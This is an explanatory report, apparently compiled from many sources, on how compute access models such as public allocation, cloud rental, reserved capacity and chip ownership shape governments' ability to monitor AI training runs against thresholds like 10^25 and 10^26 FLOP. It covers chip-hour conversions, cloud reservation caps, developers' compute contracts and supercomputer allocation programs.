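# How compute access models shape the monitoring of large AI training runs

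## What a very large training run uses and what a monitor needs to know

Training is the stage of AI development in which a model learns from data. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times explainer, describes the parameters as trillions of knobs. The knobs start at random settings, so the model's first guesses are random. A computer gives the model part of a sentence, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and turns the knobs slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this for trillions of words. Adjusting one knob once takes only a few additions and multiplications, so the job is enormous only because there are so many knobs and words.

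Engineers measure the work done by a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a run is its training compute ("compute" is short for computing power). A chip's speed has a similar unit, FLOP/s, or operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

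An AI chip, such as the A100, is a processor that does huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A single chip is far too slow to train the largest models. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and at that speed it would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore split the job among thousands of chips wired together into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. Most clusters sit inside one large data center, because sending data over long distances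 slows the work.

### Turning operations into chip-hours

Laws count FLOP. Compute providers, the companies that run chips and rent out their use, usually bill in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip for one hour. Anyone who wants to compare a bill with a law has to convert:

chip-hours = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

Peak speed is the chip's top speed in FLOP/s, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. It is always below 100%, because the chips in a cluster constantly exchange parameters and intermediate results, and a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data.

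Assuming 40% utilization, an H100 sustains about 396 trillion operations a second (989 trillion × 0.4), or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, would require about 32,500 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth as much compute, about 7 million chip-hours, or some 3,250 chips for 90 days.

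The 40% is an assumption. At 30% the larger run takes 94 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Nvidia's published figures for sustained speed on its newer GB300 chips. The company's new training software sustained 1,060 trillion operations a second per chip on 12,288 of them. In a test on 512 chips, lengthening the text that the model takes in at once from 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million cut the speed per chip from 1,258 trillion operations a second to 883 trillion. These are a vendor's results on its own model, so other developers may well do worse. Because speed dropped by 30% on identical hardware, a monitor who knows only the type of chip and the hours cannot estimate the total computation much more closely than that.

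Number format matters even more. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's throughput as a rough rule, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers down to 8 or even 4 bits. An H100 working in 8 bits would need about half the chip-hours above to perform 10^26 operations. The US rule that made 10^26 famous covered "integer or floating-point operations", so it counted low-precision and high-precision operations the same.

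A training run's total FLOP is the number of chips times the hours they run times the speed they sustain, and developers have been increasing all three. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33% and faster chips for about 27%. As a result, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

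### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Two thresholds have served as models for others. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

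Lawmakers set their compute thresholds by reference to the models that existed at the time. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) reported that the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above every model trained until then, while the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered three or four, including GPT-4. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold above the frontier applies to future models whose abilities are hard to predict, and one at the frontier covers existing models that may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but risks burdening developers unnecessarily. Nobody had measured how dangerous a model becomes at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American number arbitrary. That seems partly fair, since both thresholds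 are round powers of ten, but they had the advantage of applying to very few companies, all of which could afford the paperwork.

At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs reach a threshold set ten times above them in about 17 months. Something close to that happened with the American threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order that set it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The next month xAI released Grok-3, the earliest model on Epoch AI's list with an estimate above 10^26, at 4.6 × 10^26. That list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. A September 2026 copy of the institute's overview still gave Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. The newest estimate, from Internazionale, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27,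 against 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is roughly ten times the old American threshold and a hundred times the European one.

The Astra figure is an outside estimate, since the large companies do not publish such details, but the hardware makes it plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If each of 100,000 chips sustained the speed Nvidia reached on its GB300s, the cluster would perform 10^27 operations in about 110 days.

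Authors who want an international agreement on AI have proposed lines over a much wider range. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name numbers. The strictest of them, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor or license training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. Two others put the ban at 10^27 and begin oversight at 10^25. The conversion formula gives an idea of what each line would ask of a monitor, here for H100s at 40% utilization:

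| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | What lies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7,000 | 3 | Lowest monitoring line among the international proposals |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 325 | Lowest proposed ban |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,250 | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,500 | US reporting line, 2023 to 2025 |
| 10^27 | 700 million | 325,000 | GPT-6 Astra (estimate, slightly below) |

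Three H100s fit in a single server, and a university department may own several. Enforcing a threshold of 10^22 would mean tracking a great many small machines. At 10^26, a monitor would look for tens of thousands of chips. At Epoch AI's round figure of 1,000 watts each, these draw over 30 megawatts, excluding cooling.

### Four ways to obtain the chips

Developers come by this hardware under four arrangements, or access models.

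Under public allocation, an agency awards time on publicly funded machines to applicants. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, for example, gives researchers access to publicly provided compute.

In the elastic cloud, a customer rents chips on demand, pays for what it uses and releases them at will. Scaleway, a French provider, rents out GPUs this way. Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train Mistral Large, a French language model, by calculating how much GPU time its reported training cost would buy at Scaleway's prices.

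Reserved or leased capacity is a block of chips, or an entire data center, that a provider sets aside for one customer under contract. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, serves the AI developer Anthropic this way. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power at the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s.

Under ownership, the developer runs its own chips. SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, has the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the company used the whole site for one run at 40% utilization, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 in about two days. An overseer who learns of such a run only when it crosses one of these thresholds has no time to act.

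A developer can use several compute access models at once, and chip ownership does not reliably show who trains on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates ownership from use, noting that some leading developers mostly use capacity rented from other companies.

### Who, how much, what kind, and whether the rules are met

A monitor, whether a government office, an international inspector or a compute provider acting on their behalf, needs to find out four things about a large block of compute.

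A monitor needs to know who is training the model. An agency that allocates public compute has an application that names the applicant. A compute provider has a contract and a payment, though the customer on the contract may be a reseller, which rents compute to sell to others. When a developer owns its chips, people outside the company may have no record of how it uses them.

The monitor also needs to know how much compute the developer has used. Chip-hours answer this only in part, because utilization data stays with the developer, but they do set an upper limit. At 100% utilization and 16 bits, 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million H100-hours, and no real cluster reaches 100%. A customer who has used 10 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic therefore cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP, and the monitor can establish this without seeing the customer's work. Between 28 million and about 100 million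 hours, the records cannot settle whether the customer has reached it. Public estimates are no substitute for the developer's own data. When a developer gives no details of its hardware or data, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. In a check against models with known totals, such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

There is disagreement over what the total should include. After the main run, or pre-training, developers refine a model with further training on narrower material. The EU's law suggests counting all of this training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that later stages usually came to about 1% of it and that downstream companies repeat them many times. They wrote in May 2024, before the first reasoning models. Developers train these models at length to work through problems step by step, so the 1% figure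 may no longer hold.

A monitor also needs to know whether the work is training at all. The same chips can train a model, answer questions from millions of users or simulate the weather, and the invoice looks the same for each. The monitor has to infer the type of work from outside signals such as power draw, a task called workload classification.

Finally, a monitor needs to know whether the developer has followed the rules, and compute records help least with this. They can show that a run has crossed a threshold. But to learn whether the company then tested the model for dangerous abilities or protected it from theft, the monitor must consult the company's documents and staff or test the model itself.

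Governments want this information chiefly because they can get it before a model exists. Many abilities of advanced models are dual-use. A system that finds flaws in software, for example, can help both the people who repair them and the people who break in. A regulator can test for such abilities only after a model has been built, but compute, as Heim and Koessler point out, can be estimated before training begins and verified by an outside party such as a provider. Compute is also the most tangible input to a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips, as Sastry and colleagues argue, are physical objects that a handful of firms produce, and large numbers of them can be detected by the power they use. They also warn that monitoring may leak personal data and trade secrets and may concentrate power in whoever runs it, and they would exclude small-scale computing from monitoring.

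### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Critics doubt that training compute is a good measure of a model's risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the best known of them, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who says "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a threshold that catches one year's dangerous models may miss equally capable ones a few years later. Some models trained with relatively little compute are also very capable. Heim and colleagues, who favor governing compute, acknowledge this and cite AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

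The proxy can also overstate capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, which had more pre-training data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that policymakers moved from the claim that compute is a bottleneck for leading research, which concerns who can compete, to treating compute as a measure of how readily someone could turn a model into a weapon. The second claim needs its own evidence.

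Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but answer that it need only serve as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to choose which few models to examine, and the examination would determine what the developer must do. Heim and colleagues respond to the objection that this filter will become obsolete by arguing that, as long as scaling keeps improving models, the most capable models of any year will still come from the few developers with the most compute. Researchers still disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favor well-designed thresholds, some oppose any threshold, and others accept thresholds only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

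Better algorithms do little to weaken the filter argument, since a regulator can move the threshold. Compute that developers use after training is a bigger problem for it. A model can gain ability by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as sometimes using compute comparable to a small training run. Training thresholds don't count this compute. The effect looks large. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that technique. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping training thresholds as a pre-screen and adding rules for the use of models. Under such rules, a monitor could no longer rule out a cluster because it was not training anything.

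## Who can obtain enough chips, and on what terms

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If any customer could rent that many chips online for three months, a monitor would have to watch every account at every cloud. An expert quoted by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in *Compute North vs. Compute South* said that the largest cloud companies give the impression of being "almost omnipotent when it comes to compute or storage", but that the reality is rather different.

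The purchase process supports the expert's view. Amazon's cloud customers can now reserve enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run without negotiating with anyone, though the run would take months. No customer can get close to 10^26 FLOP that way.

### Buying chips without a salesperson

A cloud provider sets a quota on each customer's account that limits how many machines of a given type the account can run on demand. Quotas matter less for large training runs because they don't apply to reservations. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reserved machines do not count toward the on-demand limit, according to the documentation page *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Google Cloud likewise requires no GPU or TPU quota for the reservations described in its *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*.

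AWS sells reservations as Capacity Blocks. The customer chooses an instance type (an instance is a rented server, here with eight H100s), the number of instances and a range of dates. AWS then shows the available blocks and their prices, which depend on supply and demand at that moment, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The customer pays in advance and cannot cancel. A block can start within 30 minutes or up to eight weeks later, and it can last up to 182 days. Each block holds at most 64 instances (512 H100s), and an organization can have at most 256 instances (2,048 H100s) across its blocks on any date.

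Google offers less per request. A customer can reserve up to 80 GPU machines, each with eight chips, or up to 1,024 TPUs, for 1 to 90 days. Google Cloud reviews a request within a minute, and its documentation gives only one reason for refusal, a lack of capacity in the chosen location. Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode* refers customers who cannot use the service to the sales team.

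A full AWS block running for 182 days provides 2.24 million chip-hours, or about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute at 40% utilization. The table applies the same calculation to the other limits. The TPU row uses the ratio in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, where a seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. The B300 row uses Nvidia's reported speed for its GB300 systems instead of the 40% assumption.

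| Largest self-service reservation | Chips | Longest period | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one block, February 2024 | 512 H100s | 14 days | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| AWS, one block, 2026 | 512 H100s | 182 days | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| AWS, one organization, 2026 | 2,048 H100s | 182 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| AWS, one organization, 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 182 days | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Google, one GPU request | 640 H100s | 90 days | 2.0 × 10^24 |
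| Google, one TPU request | 1,024 TPUs (7th generation) | 90 days | 7.2 × 10^24 |

With H100s, an organization at the AWS limit would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 143 days. A single run would probably take longer, because AWS places instances within a block close together for fast data exchange but does not guarantee this for instances in different blocks. It also does not offer 64-instance blocks for every chip in every location. Cost is less of an obstacle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, using all 2,048 H100s for 182 days would cost about $18 million.

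Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take almost four years with the same 2,048 H100s, or about a year and a half with B300s at Nvidia's speed. By then the model would be well behind the frontier. On this evidence, elastic cloud lets a well-funded start-up reach the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but it does not let anyone train at the frontier.

The limits are commercial decisions, and AWS has already raised its own. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024) gives a maximum block length of 14 days, and its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025) gives six months. That was a thirteenfold increase in the compute a customer could book at once. AWS's announcement (2026) opening the service to US government regions kept the maximum at 64 instances and six months. Faster chips raise the ceiling even when the number of instances stays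 the same, as the B300 row shows. If a regulator relied on these caps to keep self-service customers below a threshold, the seller could change them at any time.

Reservations help monitoring in one way, because the customer must state the type and number of chips and the dates before the work begins. The provider can then calculate, sometimes weeks ahead, the most compute the reservation could deliver. With pure on-demand rental, the provider learns the total only as the customer uses the chips.

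### Negotiated contracts

Customers who want more chips have to talk to the provider. In the process described in Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer sends Google a request, and Google's staff draft a reservation. The customer then reviews and submits the draft, and Google approves it. At least one Google employee therefore knows who the customer is, how many chips they are reserving and for which dates.

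The leading developers go much further and sign contracts that run for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually detailed view of such contracts when it filed its prospectus for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* report these amounts:

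| Supplier to Anthropic | Commitment | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion or $121.3 billion, depending on the report | July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Not reported |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Not reported |

Fluidstack and Lambda are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in AI compute. The end date for SpaceX comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarizes a Fortune article.

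Published totals for Anthropic's compute spending vary widely. The Indian Express gives $895.4 billion through 2045 for compute and chips, while Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a lower figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft, and a MarketWatch figure of up to $807 billion. Reporters counted different things, some of them firm commitments and some only potential spending. According to Reuters, Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

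Some contracts are less binding. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II data centers, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). Three years at that rate come to $45 billion, so later agreements must account for most of the $120.5 billion.

SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. A monitor measuring the site's electricity use from outside would see only the combined use of SpaceX and Anthropic, two competing developers, and would need records from one of them to tell how much each used.

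Compute providers also have their own interests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell its models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors in it. A government that asked such a provider to report on its customer would be relying on a company that profits from the customer's growth and could use the customer's secrets.

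Anthropic is now trying to depend less on these suppliers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners supply a data center's land and power and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the capacity. UA.News puts the payments under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic is also buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for sites that other companies will build and operate. The operators of these sites are more like landlords than cloud providers and may see much less of the computing done there.

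Anthropic has also become open to smaller sites, first of 200 megawatts and now as small as 50. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A 50-megawatt site could therefore power about 35,000 H100s, slightly more than a 90-day training run needs to reach 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

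A few American companies own most of the chips behind these contracts. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, which Epoch AI measures mainly by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock nearer 20 million by the end of 2025.

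Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from Epoch AI's estimate of 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

Epoch AI estimates these numbers from chipmakers' revenue, company filings, analysts' figures and press reports. It assigns ownership informally, since investors or property companies sometimes own part of a data center. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but it does not expect smuggling to close the gap, which is millions of chips.

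OpenAI and Anthropic are among the heaviest users of these chips but own very few of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
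| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Own chips |

Even the smallest of the five could perform 10^26 operations in about five days if it stopped everything else, again at 40% utilization. None would do so, because most of this compute has other uses. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A monitor who knows the size of a developer's fleet can tell that a very large run is possible, but not whether one has begun.

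The five best-known developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or some 30% of the implied world stock. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding faster than the total. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, search features and ordinary cloud customers' workloads. A monitor with access to the five hyperscalers' records would cover more than two-thirds of the world's capacity, compared with about 30% for one who watched only the five developers.

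OpenAI's spending is on a similar scale to Anthropic's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, so it has not had to publish a prospectus. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contracts comes from disclosures that securities law requires to protect investors, and those requirements do not apply in the same way to a company that stays private.

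### Where the chips are

A government can most easily enforce its rules on data centers in its own territory, so Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins asked which countries host the chips that public clouds rent out. In October 2023, they listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centers in one area) of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips. Three were the V100, A100 and H100, which they date to 2017, 2020 and 2023. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions that Nvidia made for China, and the researchers found neither available in any region.

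Of the 187 cloud regions counted in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together almost as many as all other countries combined. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorted countries by the best GPU available in their public clouds. The 17 countries with A100s or H100s, which suit training, were the "Compute North". Thirteen had only V100s, which suit running finished models, and were the "Compute South". The remaining countries, including all the poorer ones, had no public cloud GPUs and were the "Compute Desert".

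The census is seriously limited as a guide to large training runs because it records whether a region offers a type of chip, but not how many it has. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with thousands. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give numbers, which providers treat as highly confidential. The experts believed American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the real gap was probably wider than the counts suggest. The census also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and smaller clouds.

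In September 2026, AWS alone offered reservations of H100s or faster Nvidia chips in ten countries. It listed H100s in São Paulo and Jakarta, although the 2023 census had found nothing better than V100s in Brazil and Indonesia. Spain had no public cloud GPUs in the census and now has H200s, the H100's successor.

By this measure Brazil and Indonesia have moved from South to North, and Spain has left the Desert. But the H100 is no longer the frontier chip. The Decoder reports that it now brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. AWS offered the newer B300 only in the United States, South Korea and India. The concentration of the newest chips in the United States has weakened since 2023 but not disappeared.

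Hosting chips is valuable to a government because it gives access to the provider. A country with training chips could require the local operator to keep records of large jobs, or to have a model's data and algorithms checked before training starts. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

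Developers can usually train in American regions without losing much performance, so a strict rule in a smaller country applies only to those who choose to train there. A country that hosts only older chips can control which models run locally but has little influence on how developers train them.

A provider's home country has power over it too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that an American company holds, wherever the data is stored, and China's National Intelligence Law may reach abroad in a similar way. Since all five hyperscalers are American, the US government has some legal power over the owners of about 70% of the world's AI compute, including chips in São Paulo or Stockholm, where Brazil and Sweden have authority over the buildings. Enforcement becomes harder when the two governments want different things from the same provider, and Lehdonvirta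 and colleagues note that states often contest each other's claims.

### Which buyers can pass 10^25 and 10^26

On-demand rental is a poor way to reach either threshold. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s that are close together and available for the whole run, and on-demand rental doesn't guarantee proximity or availability.

At least at AWS, an organization can now reserve enough chips through self-service for a 10^25 FLOP training run if it has about $14 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and is willing to wait about five months. Many companies could afford that. The provider would see each one holding four full blocks, which should be rare and easy to notice.

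A negotiated contract can take a customer past both thresholds. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $140 million. Many large corporations, several governments and the better-funded start-ups could afford that, but they have to find a seller. The Indian Express reports that Amazon and Microsoft already have more demand than they can meet, and that neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners can deliver sooner because they control land and power. At the same price, the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX alone would buy enough H100 time for almost nine runs of 10^26 FLOP every month. A newcomer competing with customers of that size may well get chips, but only after talks in which the seller learns who is buying and how much.

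A company can also get past both thresholds by leasing a building and filling it with purchased chips, even at 50 megawatts, or by owning the whole site. The buyers able to do this include the hyperscalers, SpaceX and a few well-financed developers and neoclouds, and probably some Chinese companies. Chinese companies hold 5% of the world's compute, about a million H100-equivalents. That is some 30 times what a 90-day run at 10^26 operations requires, but it is spread across many owners and includes Huawei chips that may run slower than rated. When a company trains on chips it bought, the seller knows only how many it delivered.

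## Public supercomputers and the application process

The operator of a public supercomputer knows much more about its users than a chip seller knows about its customers, because researchers have to explain what they want to compute before they get time on the machine. The agencies that run these programs collect this information to choose among applicants, but someone monitoring large training runs could also use most of it.

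The most fully documented program is the US Department of Energy's INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). It allocates up to 60% of the time on two of the department's largest machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. According to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge center that operates Frontier, researchers submitted 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, including time on a smaller machine called Polaris. INCITE accepted 75 projects. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, one of the servers that make up a supercomputer.

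### From the call to the final report

A research group that wants to train a language model on Aurora in 2027 could apply through INCITE, which accepted applications from April 8 to June 15, 2026. Researchers and organizations anywhere in the world, including companies, were eligible. INCITE expects to award each project between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine, and it asks applicants who request more for a detailed explanation.

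The group describes its research in up to 15 pages and adds a table of milestones. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, the table lists the machine, node-hours, software, storage, tasks, and start and completion dates for each milestone. Each lead researcher also submits a biography and a list of everyone they have worked or published with in the past five years. A cloud provider that sells a reservation also learns the number of chips and the dates, but it usually has no reason to ask what the work is for or who is doing it.

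The group must also provide measurements showing that its software runs well across many nodes, and AI applicants can include figures for GPU utilization and power draw. Commercial developers normally keep their utilization figures private. A group without measurements can apply for a small amount of startup time to take them, so the operator may have seen the software run before deciding on the main request.

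International panels of scientists then judge the proposal's merit, the team's qualifications and whether the requested hours are reasonable, while staff at the computing centers judge whether the software is ready. A committee of program and center managers makes the final choice, giving the most weight to potential impact. The review takes about four months. The check on the hours is probably the most useful part for a monitor, because a group that asks for ten times what its model needs will have to explain why. A cloud provider, by contrast, profits when a customer buys too much.

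INCITE publishes its awards. According to INCITE (2026), Silvia Crivelli's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora. The team plans to build a model with 100 billion parameters from the health records of millions of US veterans, following two earlier models of 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters. Most commercial training runs have no comparable public record. Even Anthropic's prospectus covers contracts rather than individual models.

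Before the group gets access, every participating institution must sign a user agreement with the computing center. INCITE also assigns each project its own scientific and technical support staff, who have experience with the machine and usually with the field. Their job is to help the project, but they also give the operator someone who understands what it is doing.

On a shared supercomputer, users submit each job to a scheduler, a program that holds jobs in a queue and starts them when enough nodes are free. Users state how many nodes the job needs and for how long, and the scheduler charges the time to the project's account. The scheduler's log records which project used which nodes, and when.

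A cloud provider's billing system holds much the same data as a supercomputer's job log, but the supercomputer's staff also have the group's plan. If the milestone table describes a month of training on 2,000 nodes and the log shows a job on 8,000, they can ask what changed. They could not tell from the log alone what either job was computing.

The group reports its progress periodically, for instance every quarter and at the end of the year. If its award covers several years, it must submit a renewal proposal for each new year of computing time. Reviewers then check whether the project met its milestones and whether its scope has changed. The researchers write these reports themselves, so a dishonest group could describe a different model from the one it trained, though the description would still have to match the node-hours in the operator's log.

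### Lighter rules elsewhere

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) requires less from applicants. It began as a pilot that gives researchers access to machines from government agencies and private companies. According to NAIRR Pilot (2025), at least two reviewers assess each proposal in a monthly round. A committee with members from every organization that supplies resources then matches successful projects to machines and can change the amount of compute. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the program to hide their proposals from the private partners.

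NAIRR requires little reporting. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, written for its own staff, researchers send two or three paragraphs after one month and again after six, then three pages at the end. Projects should finish within 12 months. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests, so this light reporting could in principle apply to a large project, though the matching committee can only give out what its suppliers offer. The program seems to be permanent. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on the grants website Granted AI, reports a $35 million award from the National Science Foundation.

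The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) operates Europe's main program, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. It is setting up 19 AI Factories, centers that offer AI computing and support, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). As of June 2025, industrial users could receive up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time, and small companies paid nothing for it (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

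EuroHPC JU asks more of applicants who want more compute. For its smallest "Playground" awards, it checks eligibility and technical fit within two working days, in order of arrival. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, with approval in four working days. Larger requests must go through the Large Scale calls, where reviewers evaluate competing proposals after a cut-off date. Large Scale projects can run for up to a year, according to *AI Factories Access Calls*.

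On H100s at 40% utilization, 50,000 GPU-hours would provide about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about seven times the strictest monitoring threshold in the proposed international agreements, but less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A quick check at this level is therefore reasonable under the EU's rules but would not be under the strictest proposed agreement.

| Program | Scale | Largest award or request | Conditions on AI projects |
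|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (US) | 75 projects in 2026, up to 60% of time on Frontier and Aurora | 3 million Aurora node-hours for AuroraGPT, probably its largest AI award | Peer review, periodic reports, full cost for proprietary work |
| NAIRR (US) | Public and private machines, monthly review | No fixed limit | Open and publishable results, short reports |
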